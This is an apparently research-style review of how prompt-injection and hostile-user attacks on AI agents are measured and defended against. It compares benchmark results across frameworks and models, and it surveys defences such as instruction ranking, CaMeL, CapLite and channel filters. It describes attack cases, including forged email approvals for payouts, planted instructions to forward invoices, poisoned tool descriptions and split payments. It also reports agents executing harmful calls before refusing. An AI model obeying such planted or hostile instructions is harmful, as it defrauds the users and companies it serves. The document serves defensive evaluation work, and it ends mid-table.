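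The benign runs are a poor baseline for the attacks because a benign verifier checks that the whole task is correct, while an attack verifier checks for only one harmful effect. Feng and colleagues give this as a reason for the low benign rate, but it also weakens their claim that the 20-point gap comes from the attacker's ability to adapt. An attacker who sent a single fixed message might also have scored above 70.5%.

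### Frameworks and models

The table compares frameworks, and Feng and colleagues ran each one with whichever of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Qwen 3.7, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 were compatible with it. They don't report separate rates for each combination of framework and model. None of the named models comes from Anthropic, so the results for Claude Code may be weak evidence about Claude.

The choice of model can matter more than the differences in the table. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and framework in August 2026, with an honest user and an attacker who planted text in material such as emails, set-up instructions and add-on descriptions. On OpenClaw alone, the attack success rate ranged from 31.2% with MiniMax M3 to 80.9% with Kimi K2.6. In VERA's single-channel setting, the largest difference between any two frameworks was 12.4 points.

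The attack success rate also depends on the framework. With GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time on Nanobot, 23.8% on Hermes and 54.7% on OpenClaw. The order of the frameworks varies by model, since attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded less often on OpenClaw (54.0%) than on Hermes (65.4%). Bai and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the model and framework together.

Feng and colleagues explain the differences between frameworks in ways this evidence doesn't fully support. They suggest, for example, that Codex mainly checks user messages and is easier to deceive through tool results. A different mix of models could produce the same 4.7-point gain. Running every framework with the same model would rule out that explanation, but it wouldn't show how Codex handles tool results on their own.

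That would require running the same scenarios with an honest user and altered tool results, which VERA did not do. Arif and colleagues' experiment shows how to do this, since they measured each half of the attack separately as well as together. VERA's gateway could already alter the results, but the testers would have to replace the attacker's messages with ordinary requests and drop the scenarios in which the only possible violation is something the user asks for.

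## What each setting shows about an agent's safety boundary

An agent's safety boundary consists of refusal, which covers the acts it won't carry out no matter who asks, and authority, which covers whose words it treats as instructions. The office assistant should never send the printing firm's customers false bank details, even if the chief executive asks. It should mark an email as read when the employee asks, but not when a stranger asks by email.

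Let $D(a,s) = 1$ if the agent carries out act $a$ at the request of source $s$, and 0 otherwise. For the fraudulent letter, $D$ should be 0 for every source. For marking an email as read, it should be 1 for the employee and 0 for the stranger. A test with a hostile user measures $D$ with the user as $s$, while a test with an honest user measures it with the author of the planted text as $s$. When an adversary controls both channels, two sources support the same act, and the values of $D$ for each source alone don't determine what the agent will do.

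### A hostile user mainly tests refusal

An agent normally has good reason to take instructions from its user. If it writes the fraudulent letter for the employee, its error is failing to refuse the request, not mistaking an outsider for its user, so the result is evidence about refusal.

The objection is that many user-only tests also measure something else. When an employee talks the assistant into paying a new supplier, the assistant fails to respect the company's authority over the user. Nakash and colleagues' study showed a different weakness, in which airline passengers lied about having insurance and the agent believed them when it could have checked.

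The objection is right about those cases, so the premise holds only for acts that are wrong no matter who requests them. A tester therefore has to identify which goals meet that condition before testing.

An agent that refuses a harmful request from its user may not refuse one from a stranger, even though the user has more authority. Chen and colleagues typed the DTap benchmark's malicious goals to the agents as plain requests, and the agents refused almost all of them. Yet the benchmark's indirect attacks, where the user is honest, succeeded between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time, depending on the agent. In one of these attacks, a forged email thread made a $2,500 payout to the attacker look like something the user had already agreed to. An agent may refuse an act it recognises but carry it out when it is disguised. However, the plain requests differed from the indirect attacks in both disguise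 and channel, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### An honest user mainly tests authority

When the user is honest, the attacker often wants something the agent would readily do for the user, such as forwarding a file. If the agent complies, its mistake is about who made the request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this failure as outside content influencing the agent as though it had authority that its source lacks.

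But following text from a tool is often correct. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe says to bake at 350°F. The recipe's author has no authority over the agent, but baking at that temperature is what the user wanted. The paper therefore counts an indirect injection only when two conditions hold:

$$s \notin S_{\text{auth}} \quad\text{and}\quad H(a) = 0,$$

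where $S_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of authorised sources and $H(a)$ is 1 if the action serves the authorised objective and 0 if it doesn't.

An agent that resists an injection may not be keeping track of who wrote what, because it can also resist by judging the requested act well. An assistant that ignores a planted instruction to wire €4,000 abroad may have recognised a scam, and it might still obey the same stranger's request to leave an email out of a summary.

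To isolate the effect of authority, a tester needs acts that the agent readily performs for its user. If the agent forwards a file 95% of the time when the user asks and 2% of the time when the request comes in a planted email, the source of the request explains the difference. If both rates are near zero, the test has again measured whether the agent refuses the act itself. Many of DTap's goals seem to have this problem, since the agents refused them as plain requests. When one of those attacks succeeds, the agent has usually both trusted the wrong text and failed to recognize an act it would normally refuse.

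### Control of both channels tests whether one failure opens the other

An adversary who controls both channels can back up a lie in the chat with a forged approval in the mailbox. An assistant that would reject either one alone might accept the two together, and only a test with both channels can find this weakness.

A higher success rate with both channels doesn't show that the channels work together, because the attacker may just have had two separate chances to succeed. The user can also tell the agent to follow the instructions in a certain email, and the test then measures only whether the agent refuses.

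An evaluation can address both points by counting the scenarios that the attacker breaks only by using both channels, and leaving out those in which the user simply orders the agent to obey the email.

### Three imagined agents

Three invented agents show what each test would miss.

- The obedient agent does anything its user asks and ignores instructions in tool results.
- The credulous agent refuses harmful acts but follows any harmless-looking instruction it reads.
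- The corroborating agent accepts nothing on the word of one channel, but acts when the two agree.

| Agent | Hostile user | Honest user, planted text | Adversary controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Fails | Passes | Fails, as often as with messages alone |
| Credulous | Passes | Passes if the planted act is plainly harmful, fails if it looks routine | Passes, unless the attacker can build the harm out of routine steps |
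| Corroborating | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The obedient agent could be acceptable in a company where only trusted staff can reach it, but it would be disastrous in public customer service. It would fail the hostile-user and both-channel tests every time, and so would an agent that also obeyed every email. Only the honest-user test distinguishes the two, and a company whose assistant reads outside email needs to know which one it has.

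The credulous agent's result depends on which instructions the tester plants. It passes if every planted instruction is to install malware or empty an account. It would fail the Gray Swan scenario about the hidden contract deadline, because marking an email as read looks like ordinary tidying.

The corroborating agent passes both of the usual tests. How much its weakness matters depends on who can write to both channels. A stranger who can only send email can't exploit it, but a customer who can both chat with a shop's agent and add a delivery note may be able to.

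Real agents fail some of the time in every setting, so the evidence consists of failure rates. These rates depend on how the testers chose and tuned the attacks, as well as on the agent.

### DTap: the same agents under two threat models

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for eight combinations of framework and model on 3,876 attack tasks. In 1,998 of the attack tasks, the user was honest and a third party planted the attack (the indirect model). In the other 1,878, the user was the attacker (the direct model). A program checked the final state of the simulated services, which for the $2,500 payout meant checking for the right recipient, the right amount and a completed transfer. The agents also did 2,806 ordinary tasks.

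| Framework and model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
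| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro looks 14 points worse than OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro under indirect attack, but about 12 points better under direct attack. With nearly 2,000 tasks in each set, chance would typically move a rate by only a point or two, so both differences are real for these attacks. Six of the 28 pairs of agents change order between the two kinds of attack, though in two of those six the agents are less than 2.5 points apart under direct attack.

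The averages weight 14 areas of work equally and hide larger reversals within individual areas. In coding, the DeepSeek agent failed against 9.5% of indirect attacks and 77.9% of direct ones. In finance, the Gemini agent failed against 60.0% of indirect attacks and 22.0% of direct ones.

In Chen and colleagues' table, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect attacks than Claude Code, although they call Claude Code the most robust under both threat models. They conclude that Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenAI's framework all resist indirect injection better than direct attacks. The difference for Claude Code is 1.7 points, which could be chance.

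The framework affected both parts of the boundary. With GPT-5.2 as the model, moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered the direct rate from 58.8% to 38.6% and the indirect rate from 46.7% to 35.6%. The 20-point drop in the direct rate came from changing the software around the model, although people usually attribute the refusal of harmful requests to the model's training.

Chen and colleagues often saw agents on OpenAI's framework and Google ADK carry out a harmful call and then refuse in the reply. They suspect this happens because these frameworks encourage the model to issue several calls at once, before it has considered what each will do. Claude Code and OpenClaw instead make calls one at a time.

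### Why the two columns aren't directly comparable

Gemini 3 Pro may be weak on authority and DeepSeek V4 Pro on refusal, but this conclusion is tentative for several reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar.

Every attack task has its own malicious goal, so the direct and indirect sets share no goals. If the indirect goals were easier for one agent, its indirect attack success rate would be higher even if it treated instructions from users and strangers alike.

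The attacks were also developed against a different agent, one running GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's framework. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to break that agent, and the benchmark consists of the attacks that succeeded. Chen and colleagues then replayed them unchanged on the other agents. GPT-5.2 on the same framework may look vulnerable partly because it resembles the agent the attacks were tuned on. An attacker who adapted to Claude Code might succeed much more often than 25% of the time.

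Finally, neither column matches a single setting as defined here. A direct attack may also include tampering with tools. This probably made little difference for the Gemini agent, because attacks that used only the user's messages succeeded 48.2% of the time, close to its overall direct rate. The indirect set is more of a mixture. It includes poisoned tool descriptions and skill files as well as text planted in emails and other content, and the Gemini agent's results varied greatly between them:

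| Where the attack text was | Gemini 3 Pro on Google ADK | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| Content that tools return, such as emails | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| Tool descriptions | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Skill files | 83.3% | 27.8% |

The Gemini agent was therefore better at resisting planted emails and comments than a hostile user, although its overall rates suggest the opposite. Its high indirect rate came largely from channels that many companies can control by choosing which tools and skills to install. However, the goals and wording again differ from row to row.

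### DTap's results by tool

Chen and colleagues found communication tools the easiest to exploit and financial ones the hardest. They give rates for individual services in one of the 14 areas, office workflows, averaged over the agents:

| Service | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| Google Calendar | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| Slack | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| Gmail | 49.7% | 47.2% |
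| Snowflake (a database service) | 16.7% | 38.1% |
| PayPal | 11.1% | 34.1% |

WhatsApp had the highest direct rate, at 80.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is probably because payments and database queries are narrow, explicit actions, so a bad one is hard to pass off as routine.

That explanation fits the direct column better than the indirect one. Gmail's rate is more than four times PayPal's when the user is the attacker, but only 13 points higher when the user is honest. Agents seem to resist an improper payment more when their user requests it than when a planted message makes it look like part of the job. But this area has only 78 direct and 107 indirect tasks for about a dozen services, so each figure is based on few goals. The pattern also doesn't hold for everything that involves money. Chen and colleagues list travel booking among the safer services, yet the Gemini agent's worst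 result in any area was 84.2%, for indirect attacks in travel.

### The same text in two places

A cleaner way to study channels is to move one piece of text between them and change nothing else. Sakib, Haque and colleagues did this with 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026). They gave the agent a tool that the attacker controlled, and put the planted text at the end of either the tool's result or its description. The user was always honest, and the user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the success check stayed the same. The tasks came from AgentDojo's four suites: banking, Slack, travel and office work.

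Some models reacted in opposite ways:

| Model | Text in the tool's result | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 did not follow the injected text in any of the 403 runs that placed it in a tool result. A tester who tested only tool results could have claimed, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate of that attack was below 1%. The same text succeeded against GPT-5.4 more than a quarter of the time when it was placed in a tool description.

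Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7–52.6%) changed order when the text moved. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, about half the pairs would change order. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, puts this on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

$$\tau \approx 1 - 2 \times 0.449 \approx 0.10.$$

Knowing which of two models is safer against text in tool results therefore barely helps predict which is safer against the same text in tool descriptions. The equivalent figure for the direct and indirect columns in Chen and colleagues' table is about 0.57, so those two rankings agree more closely, even though the threat models differ more.

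A change of order doesn't have to mean a large hidden risk, because two models with similar rates can swap places easily. Sakib and colleagues also calculated how far a test of tool results alone understates the worse of the two risks:

$$E_m = R_{\text{worst}}(m) - R_{\text{result}}(m).$$

Here $R_{\text{result}}(m)$ is model $m$'s average success rate for text in results, and $R_{\text{worst}}(m)$ is the average across suites of the higher of its two channel rates. The mean underestimate was 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for most of the mean, which falls to 2.1 points without them. Even that is probably a little too high, because $E_m$ can never be negative, so random variation between two equally risky channels raises it. Testing only tool results therefore missed little for most of these models but greatly underestimated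 the risk for two, and the results-only test could not have identified which two.

The study used one main text, which presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before using the tool. That wording suits a description, which the model reads first, better than a result, which arrives after the tool has run. This mismatch can't explain everything, since GPT-4.1 followed the text far more often in results than in descriptions. But a differently worded attack might produce a different ranking. Sakib and colleagues also found that models differed even more in which attacker goals worked on them than in which channels did.

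A small repeat of the main study in a simpler set-up gave mixed support for its findings. Gemini 3 Flash was again much more vulnerable to text in descriptions than in results, and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to text in results. Llama 3.3 70B was much more vulnerable to text in results in the main study, but more vulnerable to text in descriptions in the repeat. Which channel is weaker may therefore depend on the combination of model and harness.

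Within AgentDojo, the riskier channel was fairly consistent across suites. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three suites to predict the riskier channel in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 59.6–92.3%). Trying five pairs of tasks on both channels gave about three quarters of the benefit of testing both in full. A tester who can run only a limited number of tests could start with such a pilot and use the remaining tests on the riskier channel.

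### Defences depend on the channel too

Sakib and colleagues then tested three defences that come with AgentDojo on three models, using only the banking suite. One repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task. Spotlighting puts markers around text from tools so the model can distinguish it from instructions. The tool filter withholds some tools and their descriptions from the model.

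| Defence | Attacks in tool results | Attacks in tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut attacks through results by more than 40% but did not reduce attacks through descriptions. A company that tested only results would have adopted a defence that did not address its larger weakness, attacks through descriptions. Sakib and colleagues write that spotlighting also substantially reduced attacks through results, but their table shows a reduction of 0.7 points.

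The tool filter stopped every attack, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. An agent without the tools it needs for a task is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions. The small gains in ordinary tasks under the other two defences may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 48 tasks in each row, which would make the gain from 64.6% to 68.8% a difference of two tasks.

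### What the three studies hold fixed

| | Feng and colleagues (VERA) | Chen and colleagues (DTap) | Sakib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Whether a hostile user can also alter tool results | Whether the attacker is the user or a third party | Whether the text is in a tool's result or its description |
| Attacker's goals | Same base scenarios by design | Different in each set | Same |
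| Attack text | Adapts to each agent | Tuned on another agent, then fixed | Identical |
| Attempts | Up to ten turns in both settings | One replay of each attack | One run per task and channel |
| Success check | Same goal, so the same violation | A separate program for each goal | Same |
| Missing comparison | Altered results with an honest user | Both channels, reported separately from messages alone | Any hostile user |

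Sakib and colleagues have the tightest control but don't address refusal under pressure from a user. Feng and colleagues designed their study to cover hostile users under matched conditions, but their attacker succeeded so often with messages alone that there was little room for tool results to raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues have the broadest coverage, but the conditions in their two main columns differ in too many ways to attribute a gap to the channel.

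### What a sound comparison needs

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates can be compared. Each rate estimates a probability that depends on the range of goals, the definition of success and the conditions the attacker works under. Comparing two rates makes sense only if those probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. A larger sample would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison more meaningful. The paper's examples are about jailbreaking, but the argument also applies to channels.

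The attackers' goals should therefore be the same in every setting. In DoomArena, for example, Boisvert and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with a malicious user to 39.1% with a malicious product catalogue. But the two attackers had different goals, so the rise could reflect the goal, the channel or both.

Using the same goals in every setting makes the honest-user test less informative. In the hostile-user test, an act can count as a violation only if the user has no right to order it, which rules out acts like marking one's own email as read. A shared list of goals will therefore consist of acts that are wrong for both the user and the stranger to order. Such a list mostly tests refusal even when the user is honest, so the credulous agent would pass.

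To measure authority, a tester needs a second list, containing acts the user is entitled to order. The tester should try each act in two ways, once as the user's own request and once as planted text during another task. The rate at which the agent complies with the user's request shows whether it is able and willing to perform the act.

The attacker should also get equal attempts and equal feedback in each setting. A hostile user with ten turns who sees every reply has a large advantage over a stranger with one email, so the difference between their success rates would reflect that advantage as well as the effect of the channel. Giving the stranger ten tries and a view of the agent's replies is unrealistic, but it isolates the channel's effect. A realistic test of the stranger can follow, with its result reported separately. The attacks should also be tuned on the same agent in both settings,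 since Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack built on the target and one transferred from another model as different conditions.

Planted text can also fail because the agent never opens it. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports rates of unsafe behaviour only for tasks in which the agent reached the malicious content. If an assistant opens a planted email in 40% of runs and obeys it in half of those, the rate among runs where it opened the email is 50%, and the overall rate is 20%. The 50% rate is a better measure of the assistant's safety boundary, and the 20% rate of the risk to its owner in that task.

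All four adversaries should face the same agent, including the one who controls nothing, because an agent that does very little will pass every attack test. GPT-OSS-120B failed under 7.2% of DTap's indirect attacks on office workflows, the lowest rate of any agent in that area's main table, but it completed the user's task in only 43 of those 107 cases. Under direct attack, which usually took fewer steps, its failure rate was 61.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that it often broke down before finishing what the attacker wanted.

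Each rate also needs a confidence interval, and detecting small differences takes large samples. Feng and colleagues measured rates of 90.6% for one channel and 93.9% for two. If these were the true rates, a tester using separate samples would need about 1,000 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Running the same scenarios in both settings is often more efficient, and it shows where the difference lies. Let $n$ be the number of scenarios, $b$ the number that the attacker breaks only with both channels, and $c$ the number that the attacker breaks only with messages. The estimated gain from the second channel and its standard error are

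$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With $n = 200$, $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, the gain is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. The 10 scenarios counted in $c$ must be due to chance or a poor choice of tactics, because an attacker with both channels can always leave the tool results unchanged.

A tester looking for a corroborating agent should rerun each of the 30 scenarios in $b$ several times with messages alone and with planted text alone. Scenarios where the agent resists each channel alone but keeps failing against both together are evidence that it accepts a lie in one channel because of a forgery in the other.

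## Which defences depend on which channel being honest

Every defence relies on some text that the attacker didn't write, so a defence that works in one setting may do nothing in another. For example, an honest employee might ask the office assistant to summarise an inbox in which a stranger has sent an email telling the assistant to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. In a different attack, a dishonest employee asks the assistant to pay €4,000 to a new supplier without a manager's approval.

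### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to put the company's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version of this ranking. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be all the responses the model could give, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, starting from the highest. Then

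$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model should follow an instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. The employee's payment request conflicts with the company's approval rule, so the model should ignore the request.

The stranger's email is a harder case because the formula, read literally, only settles conflicts, and an instruction to forward invoices doesn't conflict with a request to summarise the inbox. The company could create a conflict by adding a standing rule against obeying instructions in emails. OpenAI also treats tool results as untrusted and tests whether its models ignore instructions in them.

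During training, an attacker model writes messages meant to make the model being trained break a higher-ranked instruction, and revises them after seeing the result. The instructions are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so a short program can score each response. In March 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that this training cut human attackers' success rate against GPT-5-Mini on such tasks from 36.2% to 11.7%, although the attackers made more attempts against the trained model. The model's score on OpenAI's own fixed set of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%, but its score on a public benchmark rose only from 88% to 91%. Its win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

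This training addresses both attacks on the office assistant, but it depends on the harness to give each text the right role. A pasted email gets the same rank as the user's own words, and so did a stranger's group chat post in OpenClaw.

### Filters and markings

A filter on user messages scans what the employee types but not the stranger's email. It may catch a well-known jailbreak, but the supplier payment is an ordinary request. A filter on tool results scans the email but not the employee's request. Spotlighting and repeating the user's request both steer the model towards the user over tool text, which helps only if the user is honest.

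Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, compared several defences on AgentDojo, where the user is honest and the attacker plants text. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% |
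| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the agent's useful work, while repeating the request and spotlighting had little effect on either. Progent, CaMeL and KAIROS enforce limits outside the model. Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS and wrote its policies for this benchmark, and they ran each configuration once.

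### Deriving permission from the user's request

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, plans the whole job before any model reads outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. If the employee asks the office assistant to pay the printing firm's invoice, it works like this:

1. A planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
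2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the email as a value that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the two numbers. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records that both numbers came from the email. Before making the payment, it checks a security policy on what the payment tool may do with values from that source.

Planted text can't add a step to the program, so an instruction in the email to forward the mailbox has no effect. But planted text could still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts, and then only the policy can block the resulting call. Dehghantanha notes that CaMeL therefore needs correct policies as well as a trusted request. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that the policies also check only one call at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several permitted calls.

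How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that on 15 open models, most of them small, CaMeL completed an average of 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% undefended. Some of the models often wrote programs that wouldn't run. Security held up much better, with 20 successful attacks in 13,935 runs.

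Progent has a model read the user's request and write a list of permitted calls. In the same tests, its lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Xu and colleagues concluded that small models shouldn't write their own security rules, and built CapLite so that ordinary code makes every security decision.

Before a model in CapLite reads any tool result, it lists every action that will change something. Code then allows an action only if every recipient, amount, account and web address in it appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs. The agents completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL, and used about a fifth as many tokens as CaMeL. If a user says "pay the invoice" without giving the account number, CapLite asks for confirmation, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

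*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) is less strict. It observes that tools return addresses in fixed fields, such as an email's sender, while attackers mostly write free text, such as the email's body. The system therefore accepts a destination if the user named it or a tool returned it in one of those fields. The assistant can reply to the printing firm but cannot send anything to an address that appears only in an email's body. A small set of fixed rules can make exceptions. A local model can also restore some refused actions, but not those whose destination was in text that SPILLWAY had removed as a likely injection.

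Across three models and AgentDojo's four suites, none of 2,847 attacks redirected an action to the attacker's target. The defended agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% without the defence. The count of successful attacks excludes some other harms, such as a misleading summary. Lim and colleagues guarantee the address check only against an attacker who writes free text. A stranger who emails the assistant also has a genuine sender address, and their test of that case was small.

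### Why these systems don't stop a hostile user

CaMeL, CapLite and SPILLWAY all use the user's request as the standard for what the agent may do. Let $P(q)$ be the set of acts that a request $q$ permits. The system carries out an act $a$ only if

$$a \in P(q).$$

A stranger who can't write $q$ can't add anything to $P(q)$, however persuasive the planted text is. But an attacker who is the user can choose a request that permits the act. If the employee types the new supplier's account number and the €4,000, CapLite finds both in the request and makes the payment. *ActGov* (2026) and *ROPE* (2026) rely on the user in the same way.

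An outsider can exploit this too, by getting text into the user's channel through a malicious link or through a team of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which CaMeL protected every agent. A planted instruction still caused an unauthorised email, because one agent passed the instruction on as part of a request. They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

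Refusal training has the opposite gap. It can stop a plainly harmful act no matter who requests it, but the employee might legitimately ask the model to forward invoices, so the act itself gives the model no reason to refuse.

Together, the two defences cover plainly harmful requests from the user and most planted instructions, but not the payment to the new supplier, which only the company's rule forbids.

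### Rules that bind the user

A natural response is to enforce the company's rules outside the model as well. Hempel and colleagues distinguish the principal, who gives the agent its task, from the operator, who writes the security policy. They assume both are honest in their tests, but point out that separating the two roles would let KAIROS address direct injection too.

KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request before it takes effect outside it. It can release the action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent keeps working. A language model or a person later compares each held action with the user's task and decides whether to release it. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that a refused action never takes effect, whatever the agent does, but they can only measure whether KAIROS refuses the right actions. When they made it refuse everything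 it would have held, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 85.1%.

Other systems suit the supplier payment better, because KAIROS has access to network requests but not to the names of the agent's tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules that can allow a call only if the session's history contains the required approval. *aiAuthZ* (2026) bases permission on the caller's verified identity and makes the decision on a separate machine. The assistant could then pay a new supplier at a manager's request and refuse the same request from the employee.

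Ying and colleagues combine both standards in AgentVisor. A checking model compares each proposed tool call with the operator's instructions, to stop a hostile user, and with the user's request, to stop planted text. The checker doesn't see the outside text. In tests of direct injection, AgentVisor cut the attack success rate from 83–97% to 0%, but the tasks involved only text processing, with no tools, and all the attacks were handwritten. Because the checker is itself a model, it can't guarantee protection.

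Writing the rule only in the system prompt is an even weaker defence. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" policy and recommends enforcing rules in code wherever they are precise enough.

A rule in code still depends on the record it checks, so it should look for approvals in the approval system, not the mailbox. The company also has to foresee what the rule needs to forbid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that splitting a payment into small pieces worked every time when there was no limit on the total, and never worked when there was a limit.

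### Limits on permissions, and human approval

Limits on permissions don't require either channel to be honest. An assistant that can't make payments can't pay the wrong supplier, but it can't pay the right one either. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, withholding tools stopped every attack but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. An attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do.

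Human approval helps against the stranger's email if the employee notices that forwarding invoices has nothing to do with a summary. It doesn't prevent the supplier payment if the employee who requested it also approves it, so a manager has to approve that payment instead.

Even honest users often approve actions without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Running the agent in a sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, but the remaining prompts still have to cover the actions that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

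### A test that follows planted text stage by stage

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) put a unique marker in each planted text and recorded how far it travelled. The marker could reach a tool result, then the agent's memory, then a second agent that read the memory, and finally an outgoing report. The 950 runs, from March and April 2026, covered five models and one kind of task, which was to summarise a document and email the summary.

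Without defences, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 25% on DeepSeek Chat, 3% on GPT-5-mini and never on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek resisted all 24 attacks that were already in its memory but followed all eight that arrived in a tool result. When the Claude models saved a summary for a second agent, they left out the planted text.

Wang tested four defences: a keyword filter on what the agent writes to memory, a model that checks outgoing tool queries, spotlighting, and all three together. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, attacks through tool results succeeded every time against all four defences, as did attacks that passed from a web page through memory to a second agent. Spotlighting also reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 63% to 50%.

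Wang argues that each defence watched a different channel from the one the attack used. The query checker, for example, inspected what the agent sent out, but the planted text was in what the agent took in. This can't fully explain the results, because in the two-agent test the first agent wrote the planted text to memory, which the keyword filter checked, so the filter must have failed to detect it. The same filter did stop all 12 attacks in a small test with PDF files.

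The samples are also small. Wang reports eight runs for each combination, but the total of 80 defended attack runs allows an average of at most five. Samples this small are enough to show that these defences can fail completely on a channel, but not to rank them.

### ChannelGuard's separate gates

If a filter protects only the channel it reads, a company can put one on every channel. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, did this for a team of agents, with gates for the user's request, tool results, stored memory and the messages between agents. Each gate compares every sentence $s$ in a text $t$ with a list $B$ of 20 typical attack phrases, and takes the highest similarity:

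$$\text{risk}(t) = \max_{s \in t,\; b \in B} \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(s), \mathbf{e}(b)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. The gate blocks the text if the risk is at least 0.60. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it lets everything through.

In the office assistant, one gate would check the employee's request and another would check the stranger's email. The email might resemble a phrase on the list, but the payment request probably wouldn't.

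Hossain and colleagues ran each attack 30 times per model and counted it as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer:

| Attack | Model | Without ChannelGuard | With ChannelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
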